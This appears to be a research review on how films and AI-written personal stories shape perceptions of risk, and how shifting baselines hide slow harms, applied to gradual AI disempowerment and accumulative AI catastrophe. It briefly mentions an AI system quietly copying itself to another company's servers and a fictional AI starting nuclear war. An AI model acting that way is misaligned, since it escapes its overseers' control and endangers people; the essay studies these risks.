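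The German results were similar. For *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) surveyed 1,118 cinemagoers in six cities before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, people thought climate change less likely but were more willing to act or to demand political action. According to the report, people usually picture climate change as slow warming with dangers distant in time and space, so the film's sudden freeze close at hand surprised them.

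The danger in the film seemed distant to some British viewers. In group discussions a month later, one participant said the film would make people think of the danger as "a million miles away". Lowe and colleagues suggest that British viewers felt removed from scenes of the Statue of Liberty in ice and ships in the streets of New York. Others objected to the science, or complained that they couldn't tell which parts were invented. Several said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

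### How long the effects lasted

Immediately after the film, 44% of the Norwich audience said they would try to do more about climate change than they already did. A month later, the sense of urgency had faded among those who came to the discussions. One participant said that awareness and concern would "fade away until the next thing triggers it to the forefront". A few had made small changes, usually recycling more. Only 11 people took part, all of them volunteers. They were probably more interested than the rest of the audience, so the urgency is unlikely to have lasted longer for most of the others.

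Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz studied visits to six websites about global warming between April and June 2004 and found that interest was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Because the rise began before the public could see the film, trailers and news coverage must have caused at least the first part. This supports Schofield and Pavelchak's view that a film's publicity can matter as well as its story. About four weeks of extra attention may still help campaigners who are ready for it, but two of the organisations launched their websites about the film too late to benefit from the first week.

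The evidence on *The Day After* is more limited. Six months after the broadcast, a group of high-school students from New York and Chicago discussed how it had affected them. One thought it had helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in his or her vote. Another said he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then tired of it.

In a review of research on transportation, Green and Appel (2024) say that stories change people "at least temporarily". This describes the film studies fairly well too. If concern about AI fades in the same way, a single successful film would do little to keep the issue salient, and campaigners would need a regular supply of stories or events.

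### Stories about the reader's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the As-If Machine, an AI writing system that makes the reader the victim, whereas a film shows everyone the same victims. A participant first answers questions about their own circumstances. One AI component writes a plausible beginning to the event in that person's life, another predicts how it would affect them, and a third combines these into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and a fourth component suggests the next few words whenever they pause. Participants accepted about one in six suggestions.

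In the first experiment, on science funding, people spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted payments, navigation and communication. The comparison groups again read an expert's story or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

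| Effect of the personal story, in SDs | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy support, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal story made satellite security and science funding feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised support for satellite security at least three times as much. How much closer an issue feels is therefore not enough to predict how much people's opinions will change.

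Some of this difference may come from the questions used to measure support. The first experiment used two, how much people had benefited from American science and what share of the federal budget its main medical research agency should get. The second used seven, including how important satellite security was to the participant personally. That item is nearly the same as asking whether the issue feels relevant to one's life, which was part of the measure of closeness. This overlap can't explain the whole result, though, because the personal story also raised support for spending by 0.51 SD and willingness to oppose cuts by 0.41 SD compared with the expert's story.

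Ashkinaze and colleagues think a better explanation is that fewer people had firm opinions about satellites than about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on it. The researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so this remains a plausible guess.

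### The role of familiarity

The results within the science experiment fit that guess. Before writing, participants rated their familiarity with science funding from 1 to 7. The researchers had decided in advance to compare people who answered 1 or 2 with everyone else.

| Effect of the personal story on science funding, in SDs | Less familiar people | More familiar people |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.55 | 0.16 |
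| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Support, compared with the expert's story | 0.32 | About zero |
| Support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.21 | About zero |

People who already knew about science funding felt somewhat closer to it after writing but did not change their minds about it. In the satellite experiment, the personal story affected both groups, again with larger effects on people less familiar with the topic. The difference between the groups was statistically clear only when the story was compared with unrelated writing.

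Familiarity could also reflect how much people have thought about an issue. Those who know little about it may have had fewer reasons to do so, and the writing task gave them one. Many participants in the satellite experiment said they had not realised how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card. They may have supported more spending both because they had learned something new and because the danger felt close.

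### What the personal stories leave uncertain

The mediation analysis for satellite security had the same weakness as the one for science funding, because the researchers again did not randomise closeness. A hidden factor would have had to produce a correlation of 0.56 to 0.62 to erase the result, compared with about 0.40 for science funding. But people answered the questions about closeness and support in the same sitting, and some might have described satellite security as relevant to their life because they had already decided that it mattered.

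Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. When they combined the two experiments, closeness accounted for most of the estimated indirect effect, and transportation had none except through closeness. This seems to suggest that a story works by making an issue personal rather than by being absorbing. However, the two are hard to separate, because people rated transportation partly by how well they could picture themselves in the scenario, and closeness partly by how clearly they could imagine its effects on them. A better test would ask some people to write about their own life and others about a stranger's life in the same emergency.

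Participants' comments show how a personal story can fail. Some found the 14-month wait vivid, but others didn't believe it. Among those who criticised the satellite task in any detail, 37% said the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so involved in their own situation in the story that they stopped thinking about policy. Two people complained that the AI had added false details about their lives, such as a call to an aunt who had died.

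The researchers measured everything straight after the task, so the experiments can't show whether the effects would fade as they did after *The Day After Tomorrow*. They also don't show which part of the system produced the effects, because participants received the personal details, the opening scene and the writing task together.

### What this means for stories about AI

Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the film studies were about nuclear war and the climate, so applying their findings to stories about AI is an extrapolation.

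Fiction about AI could make the danger look like fantasy. This objection has some support from audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow*, who thought climate change less likely after watching an unbelievable version of it. But British viewers also became more concerned, and German viewers more willing to act. A film about killer robots might similarly make people think that an AI catastrophe is improbable and still leave them uneasy about AI. Whether a campaigner should want that depends on whether the doubt or the unease has more influence on what people do, and the film studies don't settle this.

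Fiction could also focus people's attention on the wrong kind of harm. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog post, quotes a study in which people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* wanted to spend more on reducing greenhouse gases but understood the science less well. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI system starts a nuclear war and sends a robot assassin after its enemies. People who picture AI danger this way may not worry about a system that quietly copies itself to another company's servers. They may worry even less about a gradual loss of skills or judgement, which is difficult to film because it has no obvious climax.

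There is less reason to fear that such a film would reduce people's concern about other problems. In the Norwich study, concern about radioactive waste and species loss rose along with concern about climate change, and concern about poverty, AIDS and terrorism did not fall. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about AI also found no consistent sign of distraction.

Comparing people who have seen *The Terminator* with people who haven't would reveal little about its effect, because the film is more than forty years old and many people who have never watched it know what it is about. Researchers could learn more from a new film by offering free tickets to a random half of their participants. Suppose that 60% of those offered a ticket see the film, compared with 20% of the others, and that 44% of everyone offered a ticket and 42% of everyone else are later worried about AI catastrophe.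 The offer has raised viewing by 40 percentage points and worry by 2, so seeing the film raised worry by about 5 points among those who went because of the offer. This assumes that the offer affected worry only by getting people to see the film.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes, with dates, how AI companies might automate their own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Its popularity can't show how many people it persuaded. Readers' accounts of changing their minds are only anecdotal evidence, because people who gave up after a page have little reason to write about it.

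The research suggests that such a scenario has both strengths and weaknesses. Its detailed chain of events could help readers picture how a catastrophe might happen, which a bare probability doesn't. But the scenario is mainly about companies and governments, so readers have few characters to care about and may not see how it relates to their own lives. Exact dates also give sceptics something definite to reject, as the 14-month wait did. If a date passes without the predicted event, readers may trust the rest of the scenario less, even if its general argument is sound.

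Some films use allegory, as *Don't Look Up* (2021) does when it satirises the response to climate change through a story about a comet that politicians and journalists refuse to take seriously. Because the film doesn't depict the climate, it can't give viewers a false picture of how the climate works, but they have to make the connection to climate change themselves. Researchers testing the effects of such a film therefore have to ask about climate change, since a viewer could enjoy the jokes about politicians without making that connection.

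A version of the As-If Machine for AI would suit some dangers better than others. People could easily write about a week in which an AI system shut down their bank, or about being unable to do their job without an AI assistant they had used for ten years. Extinction is harder to write about, because the writer would die and have no aftermath to describe. People could write about the days before it, but the complaints about the satellite story suggest that many would find this too extreme to believe.

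It is also unclear whether opinions about AI would move as much as opinions about satellites. AI is constantly in the news, and liberals and conservatives increasingly disagree about whether it could end humanity, which makes it more like science funding than satellites. But few people are likely to have firm views on specific measures, such as independent audits of AI models, so a personal story might have more effect on those views.

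Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to make an invented risk feel personal. The method does not depend on the danger being real, so a company that wanted to discourage regulation could ask people to write about losing a medical treatment because a safety rule had delayed it. The experiments give no reason to think this story would feel more distant than one about an AI catastrophe.

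## Evidence on how people notice slow change, and what it implies for gradual AI harms

A gradual loss of skills is hard to film because it has no climax, and people living through one may not notice it for the same reason. Decades of environmental research on slow change suggest that a harm can be happening in people's own town, to people they know, without anyone thinking it worth mentioning.

### Creeping problems

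A slow-onset risk builds up in small steps, so that no day is much worse than the day before. Glantz, in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, contrasts such problems with earthquakes and hurricanes, to which societies respond fairly quickly. In the early 1960s, Soviet leaders began diverting more water from the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to irrigate cotton. By the mid-1970s, observers abroad could see from space that the sea was shrinking, but it continued to shrink. By the 1990s, its level had fallen by about 15 metres and it had lost half its surface area.

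Glantz describes a series of thresholds in how people respond to slow change. They notice a change, then decide it is a problem, then decide it is a crisis, then decide somebody must act, and finally act. They can stay at any stage for years. There may also be physical thresholds beyond which the damage is irreversible, but Glantz says people can often identify these only after crossing them. For example, clearing a small part of a mangrove forest for a shrimp pond looks harmless, but many ponds will eventually destroy the forest.

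He argues that the speed of a change often matters to politicians and the public at least as much as its size, and that slow change provokes little concern. He bases this on case histories rather than measurements, so he can't say how slow a change must be before concern drops. He also observes that people justify delay over global warming by saying that the worst effects are decades away, yet they ask for similar delays over famines caused by drought, which develop within months or a few years. If distance in time were the main reason for delay, few people would ask to delay action on famines.

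### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that slow losses go unnoticed partly because each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. This is a shifting baseline, in which people judge the present against a recent past that had already changed. Fishers do it too. Researchers who compared fishers of different ages found that, on their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although older people could still remember them. The gap in catches is probably too large to be explained by old fishers having had more years in which to have a best day.

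A person's baseline can also shift within their lifetime. Suppose an organisation hands 10% of its decisions to AI, the share rises by 2 percentage points a year, and staff compare each year's share with the average of the previous five years.

| Year | Share of decisions handed to AI | Average of the previous five years | Apparent rise | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 10 points |
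| 10 | 30% | 24% | 6 points | 20 points |
| 15 | 40% | 34% | 6 points | 30 points |
| 20 | 50% | 44% | 6 points | 40 points |

After 20 years AI makes half the decisions, and it still looks as though the share has gone up by 6 points. For any steady change,

apparent rise = g × L

where g is the rise per year and L is the average age, in years, of the period people use for comparison. For the previous five years, L is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3. The apparent rise depends on how fast the share is growing and not on how long it has been growing, so no year ever looks worse than the one before.

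A shifting baseline does not hide rapid growth. If the share doubled every year, it would always be about five times its average over the previous five years. AI capabilities have grown quickly, and the more likely mistake there is to underestimate future growth. Shifting baselines matter more for AI's effects on skills, habits and institutions, which may change slowly and steadily.

### How soon unusual weather seems normal

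Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how long people keep the same baseline for normal temperatures. They counted the tweets containing words about the weather among 2.18 billion that 12.8 million people posted from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They also compared each county's weekly temperature with its average for the same week in 1981–1990.

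Some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could compare places where a given temperature was new with places where people had experienced it for years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, the season and lasting differences between counties.

People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual. During the coldest quarter of weeks, a temperature 3°C below the 1980s average led to more tweets, but not in counties that had experienced such temperatures for more than five years in a row. The effect of unusual heat seemed to fade even sooner, though that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places. With dry places included, the effect of heat was smaller and much more uncertain.

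People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with most weight on the period two to four years earlier. If staff in the example above gave those seven years equal weight, L would be 5 and the apparent rise would be 10 points. If they gave the more recent years more weight, the apparent rise would be smaller.

The team also tested whether people had got used to the weather itself by scoring the mood of tweets that did not mention it. Moods were worse during unusual cold and humid heat, even after five to ten years of similar temperatures, long after people had stopped commenting on them. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal frog that stays in slowly heating water. By this they mean that people come to see a worsening situation as normal and so never correct it, although they would have chosen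 to avoid it if they had known beforehand. If AI causes harm gradually, a lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

The researchers then applied their estimate to climate projections for a century of high emissions. The warming is very large compared with a fixed baseline, but compared with the shifting one, the average year is only slightly warmer than people would expect, and 26% of years seem cooler than normal.

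These results concern what people find worth mentioning, which is closer to salience than to belief. Someone may know that winters have changed and see no reason to post about it. The researchers also compared places over less than three years instead of following individuals, some of whom will have moved from somewhere with different weather. News organisations sent fewer than 5% of a sample of the tweets, but their coverage could have influenced what other people discussed. Changes in average temperature are also especially easy to miss, and Moore and colleagues think that people may find it harder to get used to floods, storms and fires.

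Other research suggests that when people don't notice a slow change, they rely on what they already believe. In a survey of Floridians, many could not tell that the temperature had risen over the previous five years, and respondents' sense of risk depended more on their politics and personal beliefs than on actual temperature changes.

### Smooth lines and frozen lakes

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues cite the Florida survey among their evidence for the boiling-frog effect. They wanted to know whether presenting the same slow trend differently could counteract the effect. The figures here are from this manuscript, which was later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

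In the first experiment, 766 American participants (after exclusions) read about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature in each year from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those years. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, so that the link between year and temperature was exactly as strong as the link between year and freezing.

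| What people rated (1 to 10) | Saw temperatures | Saw whether the lake froze |
|---|---|---|
| How much climate change had affected the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much the temperature had changed | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much the frequency of freezing had changed | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The difference in the first row is about 0.4 SD. In the second row, oddly, people who had seen no temperatures thought the temperature had changed more than people who had seen 80 years of temperatures did. A replication with 440 people and a version with a trend line drawn through the temperatures both gave similar results for the effect on the town. The frozen lake's advantage therefore can't come only from people failing to spot the upward slope.

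A second experiment tested one possible reason. The researchers built both kinds of graph with a constant underlying change, but 73% of the people who saw the freezing record said it contained a marked break from the usual pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The people who saw the freezing record also agreed more closely on when the break had happened. People who thought they had seen a break rated the effects of climate change higher (7.65 against 6.7), although the researchers did not randomise this belief.

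Liu and colleagues showed that the illusion isn't simply carelessness. They wrote a statistical model that treats every year as an equally likely date for a break, and then asks how well the data fit one pattern before that year and another after it:

P(break in year i | data) ∝ P(data | break in year i)

With the freezing records, the model also tended to identify a few years as likely break points. With the temperatures, it spread the probability more widely across years, because normal variation in winter temperatures can hide a slow rise. When the researchers set this variation much lower than it really was, the model became more likely to find a break in the temperatures too.

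In a third experiment, 235 people saw real records from one of five lakes. As before, those who saw the freezing record gave the higher rating, 7.76 against 6.71, a difference of about 0.5 SD. The researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest trends, so a typical lake might produce a smaller difference.

Part of the effect may be emotional, since a lake that no longer freezes means no skating. To test this, the team gave some people the same yes-or-no graph with the labels "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The difference in labels accounted for some of the effect when the trend was weak, but made little difference when the trend was clear.

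In experiments lasting about two minutes, participants saw 80 years of records at a glance. People who live beside a lake experience one winter at a time, and nobody has shown that yes-or-no events keep them from getting used to new conditions. The experiments also measured how large people thought the effects were, not whether they were worried or would act. Even when the records are accurate, this method can give readers the false impression of a sudden change.

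### Two arguments about gradual AI catastrophe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also, less obviously, because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxes from working citizens, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

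If AI does most of this work more cheaply, the dependence ends, and so does much of the pressure to look after people. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and governments face similar competition from other countries. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may come to resemble an oil state, with little need for its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies enriched by AI could lobby for weaker rules and then grow richer under them.

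They address the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Part of their answer is that the change could be hard to notice. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, so rising output and better public services mask the loss. But most of their answer is about coordination. A firm or country that sees the problem clearly still loses out if it alone refuses to hand decisions over to AI. Their argument therefore depends less on people failing to notice slow change than it may seem to, because a harm that everyone can see may still continue.

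Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which small harms weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse, depends more on people failing to react. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, manipulated information has made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. She compares the collapse to glass shattering under increasing pressure.

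People would surely notice many of these events, since a power grid failure would be reported in the news. But they might miss the connection between the events and how much harder it has become to recover from the next one. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, which could reassure people that the system still works.

Both arguments include fears about losing skills and shared knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The skill can then decline before AI is good enough to replace it, which gives people another reason to rely on AI. Kasirzadeh describes people losing the means to check what is true. As fabricated documents become indistinguishable from real ones, institutions that vouch for facts lose authority, and eventually people can't trust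 a message that seems to come from a friend.

### Whether slow change leaves time to adapt

One objection to both arguments is that a slow harm, unlike a sudden one, gives people years to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a stronger version of this objection. He argues that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in real societies people have interpreted new technology, formed movements against it, and changed its course. Their expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists, and calls this a social singularity.

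Some of the polling supports him. Without a catastrophe to prompt them, most Americans already want safety rules even if these slow AI development, and young people have become angrier about AI while using it about as much as before.

But Jedlička overstates when he says that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation at length, and explain why each might become less effective. They also warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If governments support people who have lost their jobs, those people become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on their taxes. Opposition may well arise, and the dispute is over whether it would arise early enough to work.

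Slow change helps people adapt only if somebody keeps an old baseline, because people whose baseline shifts along with the change may never object to it. In the example above, suppose staff will object once AI's share of decisions seems 15 percentage points above what they consider normal. If they remember the original 10%, they object in the eighth year. If they compare each year with the previous five, they never object. If each employee's baseline is the share on the day they joined, somebody will object only if people stay in the job for eight years.

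Moore's results on mood are some evidence that people don't adapt easily, because their moods still suffered after years of similar weather. But temperature is a poor model for AI in one respect, since individuals can do little about the weather, while many can decide not to use an AI assistant for a particular task.

### What distance can and cannot explain

If a person's writing is getting worse because an AI assistant does most of it, the harm is happening now, at their own desk, to them. They may accept this and still not know how much skill they have lost.

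The American polls suggest that people readily worry about gradual harm once someone names it. People also notice some changes in themselves. Panel members, for example, reported growing dependence on AI while their negative attitudes to it weakened, though the dependence may not have harmed them. This resembles the way people stop commenting on the weather, except that the panel members' unfavourable feelings also faded.

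Surveys of this kind cannot settle whether people notice lost skills, because respondents have to judge any change against their own memory of how skilled they were. Researchers would need to compare what people say with how they perform. Each year, they could ask a group to write a report without AI and say whether they were getting better or worse at it. At the end, graders who did not know the dates would score all the reports together. If scores fell while most people reported no change, that would be good evidence of an unnoticed loss.

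If people miss slow change because they lose track of how things used to be, proximising (making the harm feel closer) is the wrong remedy. Telling someone that AI is affecting their skills today doesn't tell them how good those skills were before. They may agree and carry on, because today is much like last month.

An experiment could test whether distance or a shifting baseline keeps concern low. All participants would see figures for the share of hiring decisions that employers leave to AI. Some would read that the figures came from employers in their own city, and others that they came from another country. Within each group, half would see figures for the last five years and half for the last twenty. If distance keeps concern low, the local figures should raise it. If the shifting baseline does, the longer record should raise it wherever the figures come from.

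Distance may explain more about the people in charge. Glantz points out that the officials in Moscow whose decisions shrank the Aral Sea were not harmed by them. He calls such people "risk makers" because they create risks for others. An executive who replaces junior staff with AI may likewise never meet the people who would have learned the trade in those jobs. Making the harm feel closer to the executive could conceivably help, but the climate experiments give little reason to expect much from a message alone.

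Even officials who see a slow problem clearly may have no reason to act on it. In an article described by the Environmental Law Institute, Robert Olson and Dave Rejeski argue that slow environmental threats outlast the periods for which governments budget and plan. American political appointees stay in their posts for two years on average, so they tend to treat such problems as low priorities, and would do so even if the harm were near where they live.

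### Markers that could make slow change visible

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have. Their suggested measures include AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely read or watched material that people created, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether citizens can understand them. They admit that there is often no outside standard for how well these systems serve people, and they list where any tipping points lie as a research question. Kasirzadeh also leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work.

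A marker can be useful even if it isn't a tipping point. Climate scientists adopted a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level as a reference point. Although Glantz says the figure has no particular scientific significance, it has a fixed starting date. Similarly, a chart of AI's share of decisions that always begins in 2026 would prevent viewers from unknowingly replacing the original baseline with a newer one.

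Liu's experiments suggest adding yes-or-no events to the record. A hospital could record each year whether it got through a day without its AI systems. A school could record whether at least half its leavers passed an unaided writing test, marked to the 2026 standard. The standard would need to stay fixed because, if examiners lowered the pass mark as results fell, the record would adjust to the decline just as people's expectations do.

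Such markers can change too late to warn people. The lake graphs don't show this problem because those lakes sometimes failed to freeze even in the early decades, so readers saw scattered warnings that became more frequent. But if a hospital passes a test through 20 years of decline and only then fails it, people get no early warning, and each pass may reassure them. Designers should therefore choose tests that some hospitals or schools already fail, and publish the underlying scores as well.

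Alarming thresholds can also backfire. Glantz describes how scientists in the late 1970s suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up and rapidly raise sea levels by about 8 metres. Further research then sharply reduced the estimated probability. He warns that claiming catastrophe is imminent can damage a cause if the facts turn out not to support the claim. A campaigner who announced that people would lose the ability to write by 2030 would run the same risk.

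Measurement of unaided skills would need to begin before much has changed, since nobody can later test the skills people had in 2026. Workers who start their careers after 2026 may never have done the job without AI, just as the young fishers had no memory of a better catch.
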